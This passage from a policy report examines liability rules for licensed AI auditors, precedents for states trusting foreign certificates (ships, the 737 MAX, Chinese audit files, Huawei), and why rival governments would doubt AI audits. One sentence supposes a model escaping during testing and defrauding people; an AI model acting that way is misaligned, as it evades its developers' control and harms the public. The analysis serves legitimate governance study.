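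- An IVO might be safer after a large disaster than a small one. If an accident killed 60 people, the IVO would be immune. If it killed 40, ordinary negligence law would probably apply, unless a court decided that a catastrophic risk had partly come true.
- The firms that do the annual compliance audits would get no immunity, because they have no licence. An accounting firm could therefore face more legal risk from the easier of the two audits.
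- A laboratory that ran the biology test for an IVO as a subcontractor could not be sure of its position. The bill has it "stand in the place of" the IVO and gives it the same obligations, but doesn't mention the immunity.

The victims could still sue the developer, which section 5(q) does not protect.

The PREP Act grants broader immunity, but only after an official declaration about a particular threat, and only for a stated period. It also provides a public fund that pays for medical costs, lost income and survivors' benefits when a covered product seriously injures or kills somebody, whether or not anyone did anything wrong. The FRONTIER Act copies the immunity but not the fund, and its immunity would last as long as the law did.

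### What immunity would cost

Supporters of the immunity can reasonably argue that no auditor could pay for a catastrophe. An IVO with six clients, each paying $5 million a year, would take in $30 million a year, so a $1 billion disaster would cost it about 33 years' income. Insurers are already reluctant to cover developers and would not want to cover an auditor's liability for such a disaster either.

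Without protection from liability, firms with valuable businesses to lose might refuse audit work and leave it to firms with few assets. Airia, a software vendor, expected the draft's liability protection to encourage auditors to enter the market. Auditors who fear being sued might also write reports too vague to be proved wrong, and a government could not vouch for much based on such reports.

The argument against immunity is that careless work would cost the auditor very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the IVO in the opening example saved $1 million by testing the wrong version of the model, and that this raised the chance of the attack by 1 in 1,000. The attack costs the victims $2 billion, so the IVO's $1 million saving costs other people $2 million on average. Suppose also that the IVO has $100 million in assets and insurance, and that a court would find that it owed the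 victims a duty unless a law prevented this.

| Rule | What the IVO pays after the attack | Share of the victims' loss | IVO's expected cost from skipping the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $100 million, all it has | 5% | $100,000 |
| Liability capped at $25 million | $25 million | 1.25% | $25,000 |
| Section 5(q) | Nothing | 0% | Nothing |

Immunity deters carelessness least, but in this example even unlimited liability doesn't deter it enough. The IVO can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss from skipping $1 million of work is only $100,000. If it cared only about money, it would skip the work under all three rules. Lawsuits against auditors are therefore a poor way to prevent rare disasters or pay for the damage.

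Lawsuits against IVOs would be more useful for smaller, more common failures, and a cap on damages would make IVOs easier to insure. Germany caps what the auditor of a listed company must pay for ordinary negligence at €16 million. A similar cap for IVOs that excludes fraud and gross negligence would be better than section 5(q). An insurer could price a $25 million policy, and would want to know how the IVO ran its tests before selling one.

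### Whether losing a licence is enough

A licence can be worth more to an auditor than anything a court could take from it. Suppose the IVO's licence is worth $50 million in future profits. If it could lose the licence only after an attack, the threat would add just $50,000 to the expected cost of skipping the work. But a supervisor can look for skipped work before any attack, by repeating checks or planting faults. If this exposed skipped work more than 2 per cent of the time, and the IVO then lost its licence, skipping the work to save $1 million would no longer be profitable.

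A government that checks auditors often could therefore give them a good deal of immunity without making them careless. The FRONTIER Act would grant immunity without requiring regular checks. The Under Secretary could revoke a careless IVO's licence only after somebody discovered the carelessness, and might hesitate even then because auditors are scarce.

The bill's smallest penalty for an IVO is the loss of its licence. It forbids an IVO to knowingly make a material misrepresentation, but its fines for breaking the IVO rules apply only to developers. An IVO that lied could lose its licence, and the people responsible could face up to five years in prison under a separate federal law against false statements to the government. An IVO that was merely careless would risk only its licence. Congress should add fines for IVOs, since officials would probably be more willing to impose a $2 million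 fine than a penalty that closed the firm.

### When the developer misled the auditor

A developer could deceive its auditor much as PIP deceived TÜV. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for denying an IVO access, or for a material misrepresentation or omission in the report it sends the Under Secretary after each assessment.

However, the bill doesn't expressly forbid lying to the IVO. If the auditor asked how many data centres the company used, and a manager left one out, the Attorney General would have to argue that a false answer amounts to a denial of access. An express prohibition would be safer, like the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes it illegal for a company's directors and officers to mislead the auditors of its accounts.

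A developer's state of mind also matters when the developer makes a declaration directly to the government. A company would be committing a crime under the general law on false statements if it knew its claim about its training runs was false, but not if it had sincerely overlooked a run, as Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts in July 2026. To encourage careful declarations as well as honest ones, a government could require a named executive to describe the search behind each declaration, and fine the company if the search was inadequate.

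An auditor could sue a developer that deceived it, or insist on a contract in which the developer promises to cover the auditor's losses. Such a promise is worth little if the developer goes bankrupt, as PIP did.

### What a certificate does for the developer

Some proposals would protect the developer as well as, or instead of, the auditor. Under Ball's voluntary scheme, a certified developer would have a *safe harbour* from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models. It would still be liable if, for example, a model escaped during testing and defrauded people. The developer would lose the protection through gross negligence, but not through ordinary carelessness.

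Ball compares AI to telephones and electricity. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. He argues that because people use intelligence for nearly everything, almost any misuse of an AI model would count as foreseeable, and a developer could end up paying for much of the world's crime. Lawyers would also pursue whoever had the most money. If a customer did harm with Manus, a Chinese AI agent that used one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its share of the blame.

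Ball adds that victims receive only about half of the money paid out in American injury lawsuits, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under a federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. This is a good argument for a compensation scheme, but his outline of the safe harbour doesn't include one. The comparison with telephones is also weaker for the most dangerous misuse, because a model might supply knowledge of biology that a criminal lacked, while a telephone only carries the criminal's words.

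A law that combined Ball's safe harbour with section 5(q) could leave the families in the example with nobody to sue except the attacker, because the developer had a certificate and had not been reckless, and the IVO, though careless, would be immune. The FRONTIER Act does not combine the two, but Congress could easily do so as a compromise, since developers and auditors would each want protection. A certificate that blocks lawsuits is very valuable, which gives developers another reason to look for a lenient auditor.

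California considered a similar arrangement in SB 813. AI Frontiers describes a proposal in the bill that would have let developers earn protection from civil liability by meeting the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. That proposal failed, and California later passed its voluntary IVO scheme into law under the same bill number.

Connecticut offers developers much less. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a company can tell a court that an IVO verified its model, but only when a private party sues it over personal injury or property damage. The harm must also be of a kind that the state approved the IVO to check. When the attorney general or a state agency brings the case, the company can't use the certificate at all. (The scheme began in an AI bill, but lawmakers moved it to a consumer-protection bill that also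 covers baby food and mould removal, as the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) records.)

Suppose a state-approved IVO has certified a developer's protections against cyberattacks, and a hospital sues the developer after hackers used its model. The developer could show the jury its certificate as evidence that it had been careful, but the jury could still decide otherwise. If another customer used the model to make a poison, the certificate would not help, because it covers only cyberattacks. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, calls this "evidentiary support" a meaningful incentive to seek verification. That may be optimistic, because courts often let defendants show that they followed recognised safety practices even without a special law.

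A company loses the benefit if it acted wilfully, wantonly or recklessly, materially misrepresented something to the IVO, or failed to make a correction the IVO required. This exception is sensible but carelessly worded. For such a company, the Act removes the whole rule on evidence, including the ban on using the certificate against the state. Read literally, this returns a reckless company to the ordinary rules of evidence, which might let it use the certificate in more cases than an honest company could. A court would probably avoid that reading. If recklessness was the issue at trial, though, the court might still have to decide it before the jury saw the certificate.

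For a government that may rely on the same auditors, Connecticut's approach is better than a safe harbour. The Act gives IVOs no immunity, and a certificate does not end a lawsuit, so the injured person's lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes in the certificate. Their cases would gradually produce public evidence of how often auditors sign false statements, which foreign governments now have to guess.

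### The government that repeated the statement

The other state would have little chance of successfully suing the American government for passing on the false test claim. The United States lets people sue it for many kinds of negligence, but not for misrepresentation. Other countries' courts would normally treat the United States as immune, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

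The government's commitment would depend on its wording. If it had said "A licensed auditor found that the model scored below the threshold," the statement would still be true after the attack, whereas "The model scores below the threshold" would be false. "We will not allow the sale of a model that scores above the threshold" would be a promise. The International Court of Justice held in 1974, in ruling on French statements about nuclear tests, that a state can bind itself by a public promise. Government lawyers would prefer the first wording, which is the least useful to the other state.

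The American government could recover little from the auditor. Courts do not usually award damages for a diplomatic quarrel, and section 5(q) covers "all claims for loss", which appears to include the government's own. The government could revoke the IVO's licence, but the other state might still suspect that the government had known the truth. The government would be better placed if it had agreed beforehand to correct any false assurance within a few days of discovering the mistake, and to let the other state see how the mistake had happened.

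## When have states accepted each other's private certificates?

A government takes less risk in accepting a foreign assurance if it can check the facts itself. Ships arrive in port every day with safety certificates that private firms issued on behalf of foreign governments, and the port's own inspectors decide whether to believe them. States have similar arrangements for aircraft, company accounts and computer security products. Britain also spent years examining equipment from a Chinese supplier that it did not fully trust.

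### Ships and port inspectors

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a country, which must make sure the ship meets international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions. Most flag states leave the surveys to *classification societies*, private bodies such as Lloyd's Register, DNV and RINA (which certified the ferry that sank in the Red Sea). The shipowner usually picks the society and pays it.

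The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the United Nations agency for shipping. Under the IMO's *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)* (2013), a classification society must publish its rules and must not design, build or own the ships it certifies. It also must not depend substantially on one company for its income, a rule that an AI auditor with five clients would find difficult to meet. The flag state must assess a society before authorising it, but the Code's provisions on supervising it afterwards are only advisory.

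An owner who wants a lenient certifier can also register the ship in a lenient country, so ports keep the right to inspect foreign ships. IMO's *Port State Control* calls this a "second line of defence". Inspectors first check that the ship's certificates are valid. If they have clear grounds for thinking the ship does not match its certificates, they examine it in more detail and can detain it until the owner fixes the faults.

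Port inspectors often find faults on ships. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), the annual report of a group of European countries and Canada, reports 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found at least one fault in 60 per cent of them and detained the ship in 4.18 per cent, up from about 3 per cent just before the pandemic. They also banned ships from the region's ports 19 times. Inspectors in Asia and the Pacific detained ships in 3.53 per cent of 35,546 inspections, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. The detention rate around the Black Sea was 9.07 per cent, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*.

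These inspections produce a public record of how reliable each certifier is. Between 2023 and 2025, Paris MoU inspectors carried out 18,350 inspections of ships that DNV had certified, and in 26 cases they detained the ship for a serious fault they blamed on DNV. For the Bulgarian Register of Shipping, the figures were 11 detentions in 273 inspections, a rate nearly 30 times as high.

The Paris MoU grades flag states by a formula that allows for bad luck. It treats a detention rate of 7 per cent as acceptable, and puts a flag on its "black list" if, over three years and N inspections, detentions exceed:

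0.07 × N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

A flag with a true detention rate of 7 per cent would go over this limit only about one time in 20. For Palau, with 517 inspections, the limit was 46 detentions. Its ships had 60, so Palau is on the black list. Only ships from "white list" flags can qualify as low-risk. Low-risk ships face fewer inspections, so a good record saves owners time and money.

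The Paris MoU grades a classification society only if its ships have had at least 60 inspections in three years. Foreign governments have no similar grades for AI auditors and would struggle to produce them. If an AI auditor examined two developers a year, and a foreign inspector rechecked every audit, it would take 30 years to reach 60 inspections.

These figures don't show how many certificates were false when a society signed them. Inspectors pick out riskier ships, which raises the rate. A ship can also fall into disrepair after a survey. Inspectors can miss faults too, especially if they look mostly at documents. The IMO revised its inspection procedures in late 2025, and the Bahamas Maritime Authority's *IMO Procedures for Port State Control 2025* (2026) warns owners that the new version is much less tolerant of "paper compliance".

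The system also works between rivals. Portugal lets the China Classification Society certify its ships, as DGRM's *Recognized Organizations (ROs)* shows, and that society is in the Paris MoU's top performance category. The Tokyo MOU includes China, Japan, Russia, Australia and Canada, and keeps its inspection database in Moscow. The Paris MoU suspended Russia in May 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and the link between the two databases is down. But Russia remains a full member of the Tokyo group. (One of its inspectors even won the group's 2025 prize for the best photograph of a fault.)

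Port inspectors have no routine way to reach ships that avoid ports. The Paris MoU reports growing trouble with false flags, fraudulent certificates, and ships that pass along its members' coasts without stopping. An undeclared training run would present the same problem, because a foreign inspector can only recheck what somebody has declared or detected.

### The 737 MAX

The country where a manufacturer builds an airliner normally approves the design, and other countries largely rely on that approval after some checks of their own. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. Foreign regulators who relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX were therefore relying partly on Boeing.

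The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its flight software included a new function called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. The FAA told airlines to give pilots new emergency procedures, and the rest of the fleet kept flying. A second plane crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346.

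Foreign regulators then stopped waiting for the FAA:

- **11 March.** China grounded its airlines' aircraft, and Indonesia did the same, according to Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019).
- **12 March.** Singapore went further and banned all 737 MAX flights, including those of foreign airlines, as Fortune (2019) reported. The FAA was still saying that no conclusive evidence linked the two crashes.
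- **By the morning of 13 March.** The European Union, Hong Kong, Thailand and Lebanon had imposed bans. Fortune (2019) described a "global standoff", with the FAA repeating that it saw no safety issue.
- **Later on 13 March.** Canada closed its airspace to the aircraft, and the United States grounded it shortly afterwards. Aviation24.be's *The Boeing 737 MAX aircraft has been grounded since* puts the number out of service by 18 March at 387, which was all of them.

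Foreign regulators could bar the Boeing 737 MAX from their own airspace without proving that the FAA was wrong, and they did so within three days of the second crash. But they had kept relying on the FAA for more than four months after the first crash, so their right to check had little effect until the second.

The FAA later invited nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU, to examine how it had approved the flight controls. The team spent two weeks going through certification documents held by Boeing. The review is a precedent for AI because Chinese officials read an American manufacturer's safety files, though it happened only after two disasters.

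In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that following every rule does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe. Boeing had designed MCAS, a flight control function, for one kind of high-speed turn and then adapted it for low speeds, which made it much more aggressive. According to AIN's summary, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the FAA didn't know enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it, and Boeing staff working on the FAA's behalf had faced "undue pressures".

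The FAA treated the 737 MAX as a modified version of a design it had first approved in 1967, so reviewers did not have to re-examine parts that the changes did not affect. The team also found that this process worked for separate changes but did not properly assess their combined effect. An auditor could make the same mistake with an AI model that changes every few weeks by examining each update on its own.

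The review held that with adequate FAA oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety", according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. A separate American committee was more positive, and opposed any attempt to "systematically dismantle" the system, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. Both positions are defensible given how rarely airliners crash, but they assume that the government understands what it has delegated, which the FAA did not in the case of MCAS. A later panel on delegation made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, and the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) accepts them all.

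Foreign regulators also decided for themselves when the 737 Max could return to service. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020. The EU's regulator did so ten weeks later, after its own review and test flights, and China waited until December 2021. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the findings a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy, and the separate reviews suggest that the article was right.

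### Chinese audit files

Hundreds of Chinese companies sell shares in the United States, and accounting firms in China or Hong Kong audit many of them. American law requires any firm that audits such a company to let the PCAOB, the US accounting board, inspect its work. For years China refused to allow these inspections, partly because it said audit files might contain state secrets, so American investors relied on audits that no American inspector could examine.

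Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's audit firm for three years in a row. A year later, in *PCAOB Makes HFCAA Determinations Regarding Mainland China and Hong Kong*, the PCAOB (2021) formally found that China was preventing full inspections in both places, which began the three-year count.

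China signed a protocol with the PCAOB on 26 August 2022. It allowed the PCAOB to choose which audits to inspect, read the complete files, interview the auditors and pass what it learned to the SEC. PCAOB staff tested the agreement in Hong Kong from September to November (National Law Review). They inspected eight audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm (Caproasia, *United States Accounting Board Secures Full Access to Inspect China Firms*, 2022). On 15 December the PCAOB (2022) announced that it had complete access for the first time and withdrew its earlier finding.

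The inspections were worthwhile because they found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, as the PCAOB reported in May 2023. That November, the PCAOB fined three firms in China and Hong Kong and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. Two PwC firms whose staff had shared answers to training tests paid most of that amount.

The PCAOB credited the Act for China's change of mind, and the timing supports this. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* says the deal may have saved hundreds of companies from losing their American listings. *Statement on PCAOB’s Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022) is more critical, saying that full compliance had taken "more than 15 years and an act of Congress".

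The threat remained in place in 2026. Congress had shortened the period from three years to two in December 2022. Under the rules in the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*, the board must make a new finding if a foreign government blocks it again. China's access to American investors therefore depends on continued cooperation. The arrangement also depends on the PCAOB having enough inspectors to send after its recent cuts.

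This dispute is the closest of the five precedents to the AI problem in one respect, because the Americans wanted to check the auditors rather than the companies. It also shows how much leverage that can take, since the United States could threaten to take away something Chinese companies badly wanted. China has no equivalent threat against American AI developers, which do little business selling models there.

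### Security products and the cap on recognition

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and disk encryption. A licensed laboratory, often a private company, tests the product. A national scheme, usually run by a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other members of the mutual recognition arrangement accept, according to Common Criteria. This saves the manufacturer from paying for a new evaluation in each member country.

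The standard has seven levels of scrutiny. At level 1, the laboratory mostly checks that the product does what its documents describe. At level 4, it also studies the design and some of the source code. Level 7 requires a mathematical treatment of the design.

Members must normally recognise each other's certificates only up to level 2. A product that passes at level 5 in France counts as level 2 in Canada. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, recognition can go up to level 4 if the product was tested against a *collaborative protection profile*, a detailed set of requirements and tests that experts from several countries have written for one type of product.

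The cap used to be higher. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's information security agency, explains that the present arrangement replaced one from 2000, which recognised certificates up to level 4 for any product. American officials in particular had argued that evaluations at the higher levels were slow and their results hard to compare between laboratories. States therefore reduced their trust in each other's judgement, but by less where they had agreed exactly what a laboratory should do.

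Common Criteria India's *International Partners* lists two kinds of members. Some, including Australia, Canada and France, issue certificates, while others only recognise them. Cyprus joined the second group in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. China and Russia are not members, although both have adopted national versions of the same standard. Sharing a testing standard was evidently not enough for them and the members to rely on each other's tests.

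Members of the arrangement are also wary of private certifiers. Under a newer EU scheme, a private body can issue the certificate as well as run the tests. According to FMV, Sweden's defence procurement agency, a government body must license the private certifier and then oversee each certificate individually before countries outside the EU will recognise it. Members periodically assess one another's schemes and watch a new member at work before trusting its certificates.

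AI audits might have a similar cap, with states accepting each other's results only at the lowest AI Assurance Levels, where the auditor runs an agreed test on a known model. But a government that vouches for a developer to a rival state needs the rival to accept evidence from the highest levels. Even for firewalls, members of the Common Criteria arrangement don't accept each other's certificates at the highest levels, though most of them are on friendly terms.

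### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain had a centre in England examine products from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, instead of relying on Chinese certificates. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. Huawei paid for it, and according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021), it belongs to an indirect subsidiary of Huawei.

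Huawei did not control the centre's conclusions. From 2014 the centre answered to an oversight board whose chair came from British intelligence and whose members included officials, telecoms operators and Huawei itself. The centre's staff had British security clearances and could study Huawei's source code. Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* describes one of these audits, which found no major concern.

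The HCSEC Oversight Board became much less confident over time. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), it advised that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, in the report titled *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, it could give "only limited assurance" of this.

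One problem was that the centre could not confirm that the source code it had studied was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software was too untidy for the centre to repeat and compare the results. An AI auditor faces the same difficulty in confirming that the model it tested is the one a company is using.

In 2019 the board reported further serious faults in Huawei's engineering and older ones that the company had not fixed. It attributed these to poor work and ruled out interference by the Chinese state as the cause, Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post. The following year's report discussed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use. The board also had no confidence yet that Huawei could make the improvements it had promised, according to Converge Digest.

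Huawei paid for its own examination for a decade, yet the examiners kept publishing unfavourable findings, probably because Huawei couldn't switch to a more lenient centre. Evidence from factory audits also suggests that letting companies pay their auditors does less harm when someone else chooses the auditors.

The centre still could not determine whether China might one day use the equipment against Britain, which was what worried politicians most. Careful study of software can reveal bad engineering, but it can't establish that nobody will ever send a malicious update. In July 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was a change in American sanctions, which would force Huawei to redesign its products around different chips. British security officials doubted that they could manage the risks of the new versions.

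### What made these arrangements work, and where AI differs

In each case, the foreign state could protect itself when it stopped trusting a certificate. The last row of the table describes a declaration about AI that one government passes to another.

| Subject | Agreed standard | What the foreign state can recheck | Its remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | International conventions | Any foreign ship in its ports | Detains or bans the ship |
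| Aircraft | National rules that closely match | Design documents, usually in part | Closes its airspace to the aircraft |
| Audits of US-listed companies | American auditing standards | The auditor's complete files | Bans trading in the shares |
| Security products | Common Criteria | The other country's certification scheme | Counts the certificate as level 2 |
| Huawei's equipment | British security requirements | Source code and products | Removes the equipment |
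| An AI declaration | Very little so far | Nothing, unless the developer's government allows it | None agreed |

A shared standard helps because it turns a disagreement into a question of fact. If a port inspector and a shipowner disagree about a lifeboat, they can both check it against the same rule. The test claim in the invented declaration could be checked in a similar way if two governments agreed on the test, the threshold and the number of runs. They would be following the example of the collaborative protection profiles, and could start with one test instead of a complete standard for AI safety.

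Rechecking is harder to arrange for AI. Ships and aircraft travel to the foreign state, and auditors could show their files in Hong Kong, but a data centre stays where it is. Inspecting a lifeboat also reveals nothing valuable, whereas a foreign team with deep access to a model might learn how to copy it or steal its weights. Huawei did open its source code to the British government, but it wanted to sell equipment in Britain, and its code was less valuable to a rival than the weights of a leading AI model.

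The remedies all depended on the company wanting something from the foreign state, such as a berth, a runway or investors' money. They also penalized the company, not its government. Rotterdam can detain a Panamanian ship without accusing Panama of lying, and the captain, the owner and the classification society resolve the problem. If a government has itself vouched for an AI developer, a foreign state that rejects the declaration is questioning that government's word. The foreign state could block the company's service within its borders, but that would not stop the company from training another model at home.

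Most of the arrangements could also tolerate many mistakes. Inspectors detained 688 ships in a year without stopping trade in Europe, and the faults they found showed them which certifiers to watch. Aviation tolerated fewer mistakes, and foreign regulators overrode the FAA after two crashes. If a state accepted 50 AI declarations a year and 4 per cent were false, it would be deceived twice a year on average. If one of those false declarations concealed a model that could help make a biological weapon, the state might not get a chance to learn from the mistake.

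The Huawei centre is a partial precedent for the weights claim, since outsiders with long and deep access could judge how careful a company was. None of the five arrangements is a precedent for the training-run claim. In each, inspectors examined a ship, an aircraft, a set of audit files or a product that both sides knew about. No state had to certify that a company had built nothing else.

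## Would a foreign government believe an AI audit it did not commission?

A government that receives another state's assurance about an AI developer has only the report of an auditor that it didn't choose and that the other state licensed. It can't check for itself, as a port inspector who doubts a foreign certificate can by boarding the ship. A friendly government could probably accept this arrangement, but a rival would want to know how the licensing state might have influenced the auditor.

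### What allies and rivals worry about

An allied government mainly wants to avoid repeating the audit. Suppose ten friendly governments each wanted their own audit of six American developers, and each audit took ten people four months. The 60 audits would occupy 200 people for a year, and each developer would have to explain its logs to ten different teams. One shared audit per developer would occupy only 20 people for a year. Qualified auditors are so scarce that allies have little choice but to share audits.

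An ally's questions about a shared report would mostly be technical. British officials might ask whether the biology test was hard enough, or whether the auditor examined the version of the model sold in Britain. Allies sometimes stop trusting one another's regulators, as they did over the Boeing 737 MAX, but they usually suspect incompetence rather than dishonesty.

A rival government would suspect the auditor's home state of interfering. Chinese officials, for example, would doubt an American attestation that a developer has carried out no unreported training run. The American government could have directed the auditor to sign by threatening its licence, deceived an honest auditor by having the developer move the run to a military data centre, or silenced an auditor who found the run by classifying the finding. Americans reading a Chinese report would have the same suspicions, and they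 could point to a Chinese law that requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work and keep it secret.

Deception is especially hard to rule out because a government can falsify evidence that a company can't. A state could even alter the electricity bills and suppliers' invoices that an auditor would use to look for hidden chips. Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) therefore plan for cheating by adversaries with a state's resources, and warn that the security features in today's AI chips may not withstand such adversaries.

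A rival government also needs to know about AI development across the whole country, not just at the one company an auditor examines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors check that the models are what their owner says they are and that the test results are right. For undeclared computing, they must account for everything that known data centres do and establish that nobody has a hidden one. A developer's auditor can help with most of this at that developer. But even with perfect audits of all six American companies, China wouldn't know whether the Pentagon was training its own model.

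### How distrust lowers the value of a clean report

Let *p* be the chance, in the foreign government's view, that a declaration is false before it reads the audit report. Let *q* be the chance that the auditor would both detect a false declaration and report it. If the auditor never raises a false alarm, then after a clean report the chance that the declaration is false is:

p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p)

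The top of the fraction is the chance that a declaration is false and gets a clean report anyway. The bottom is that chance plus the chance that the declaration is true, since all true declarations get clean reports.

These figures are illustrative. An ally and a rival both start with a 20 per cent chance that the declaration is false, and agree that the auditor would detect a false one 80 per cent of the time. The ally thinks that an auditor who found a problem would report it 90 per cent of the time, which makes *q* 0.72. The rival thinks the auditor would report it only 30 per cent of the time, which makes *q* 0.24.

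| Reader | Auditor detects a false declaration | Auditor then reports it | q | Chance it is false after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 80% | 90% | 0.72 | 6.5% |
| Rival | 80% | 30% | 0.24 | 16% |
| Rival, if the auditor never misses anything | 100% | 30% | 0.30 | 15% |
| Rival, if the auditor is harder to silence | 80% | 60% | 0.48 | 11.5% |

The same report removes about two-thirds of the ally's doubt but only a fifth of the rival's. Even perfect detection would barely reassure the rival, which mainly doubts that the auditor is free to speak. A government that wants to reassure a rival should therefore reduce its own influence over the auditor before paying for better instruments. Most safeguards in American law and bills instead protect the auditor from the developer.

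In practice the rival would probably also start out more suspicious. If it began at 40 per cent and the ally at 5 per cent, the clean report would lower the rival's suspicion to 34 per cent and the ally's to 1.5 per cent.

A rival government would believe an unfavorable audit report much more readily than a favorable one. If an American auditor announced that an American developer had lied about its training runs, China would have little reason to doubt it, because the American government would have preferred to keep it quiet. Each such report would also be some evidence that the auditor can speak freely, which would make its later favorable reports more convincing. A government might allow a few harmless criticisms to make the auditor look independent, so the rival should give most weight to criticisms that did real damage.

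### The auditor as a spy

The rival could ask to send its own auditor, but the developer's government would suspect that person of spying, with good reason. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The inspectors had left Iraq the previous month and did not return for almost four years.

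An AI auditor could steal more than those inspectors could. An inspector could not carry a missile out of a factory, but a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Even an auditor who copied nothing would have to learn how many chips the company has and what it uses them for in order to check the training-run claim in the invented declaration. That information would tell a rival a lot about the company's research.

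The controls on an American model's weights exist largely to stop foreign intelligence services, including China's, from stealing them. If the United States let a Chinese auditor check a developer's claims about those controls, it would be showing a likely thief how the weights are protected. China does have a legitimate reason to want assurance that the weights are secure, since terrorists might steal them too, but it would have to get that assurance from someone other than its own auditor.

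Choosing a firm from a neutral country would not remove the suspicion, because any government offered such a firm would want to know who really owned it. For decades, governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a private Swiss company, without knowing that American and West German intelligence had bought the company in 1970 and were reading their messages. The full story came out only in 2020.

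### An auditor with several licences

Hadfield and Clark would let each government license the private regulators it trusts. One firm could work worldwide, with a licence from each country where it operated. Governments wouldn't have to agree on common rules. A government could copy its neighbours' licensing requirements, which would make its market cheap for firms to serve, or it could set unusual requirements and pay more. It could also agree to recognise tests that a private regulator had carried out in another country against a common standard.

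Licensing the same auditor would work well among allies. If Britain, Japan and the United States all licensed one firm, each would have examined its methods and staff, and none would need to repeat its audit. A British official with doubts could question the auditor directly and threaten to withdraw its British licence, which is much better than asking Washington for help.

Hadfield and Clark think their model might extend to China. Licences from both Washington and Beijing would make an auditing firm more believable, because each government could have rejected it. But each could also revoke its licence. A firm that reported a hidden American training run might lose its American licence, and a firm that cleared the Americans might lose its Chinese licence. Firms would therefore be tempted to write reports that neither government could object to, and those reports would probably be too vague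 to verify anything.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues, proposed an international body that would certify whole jurisdictions. The body would set minimum standards for how countries oversee their AI developers, then check whether each country had adopted and was enforcing them. It would not examine the companies or their models. The United Nations aviation agency already audits countries' supervision of their airlines in much this way.

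To enforce certification, certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Countries might have to adopt both bans to get certified.

The proposal has two advantages for a rival. Inspectors would have much less to steal, because they would examine laws, budgets and enforcement records. There would also be a penalty for giving another state a false AI declaration, which would otherwise carry none.

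However, a certificate would give the rival only indirect evidence about a declaration, because it would show that the American system for catching false declarations met the standard, not that a particular declaration was true. Foreign regulators thought highly of the American aviation regulator until the second 737 MAX crash.

The penalties would also be hard to use against the countries that matter most. An AI organisation seems unlikely to tell the world to stop importing American software. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the bodies on which Trager and colleagues modelled their proposal, publishes a blacklist of countries with very poor controls on money laundering. In 2025 the list was North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The Task Force had suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but had not blacklisted the country.

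### Foreign assessors under the EU AI Act

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows assessment bodies from outside the Union to do the work of *notified bodies*, the private firms that check certain products before sale. The EU must have an agreement with the body's home country, and the body must meet the same requirements as a European one or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The EU already has such agreements for other products with several countries, including Japan and the United States.

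An American firm working under Article 39 would apply European rules, and the EU would accept the firm's certificate because it had agreed in advance who could issue one. This seems a sensible arrangement for allies, since the importing side still decides what counts as safe and the exporting side's companies can be assessed without going to a European laboratory.

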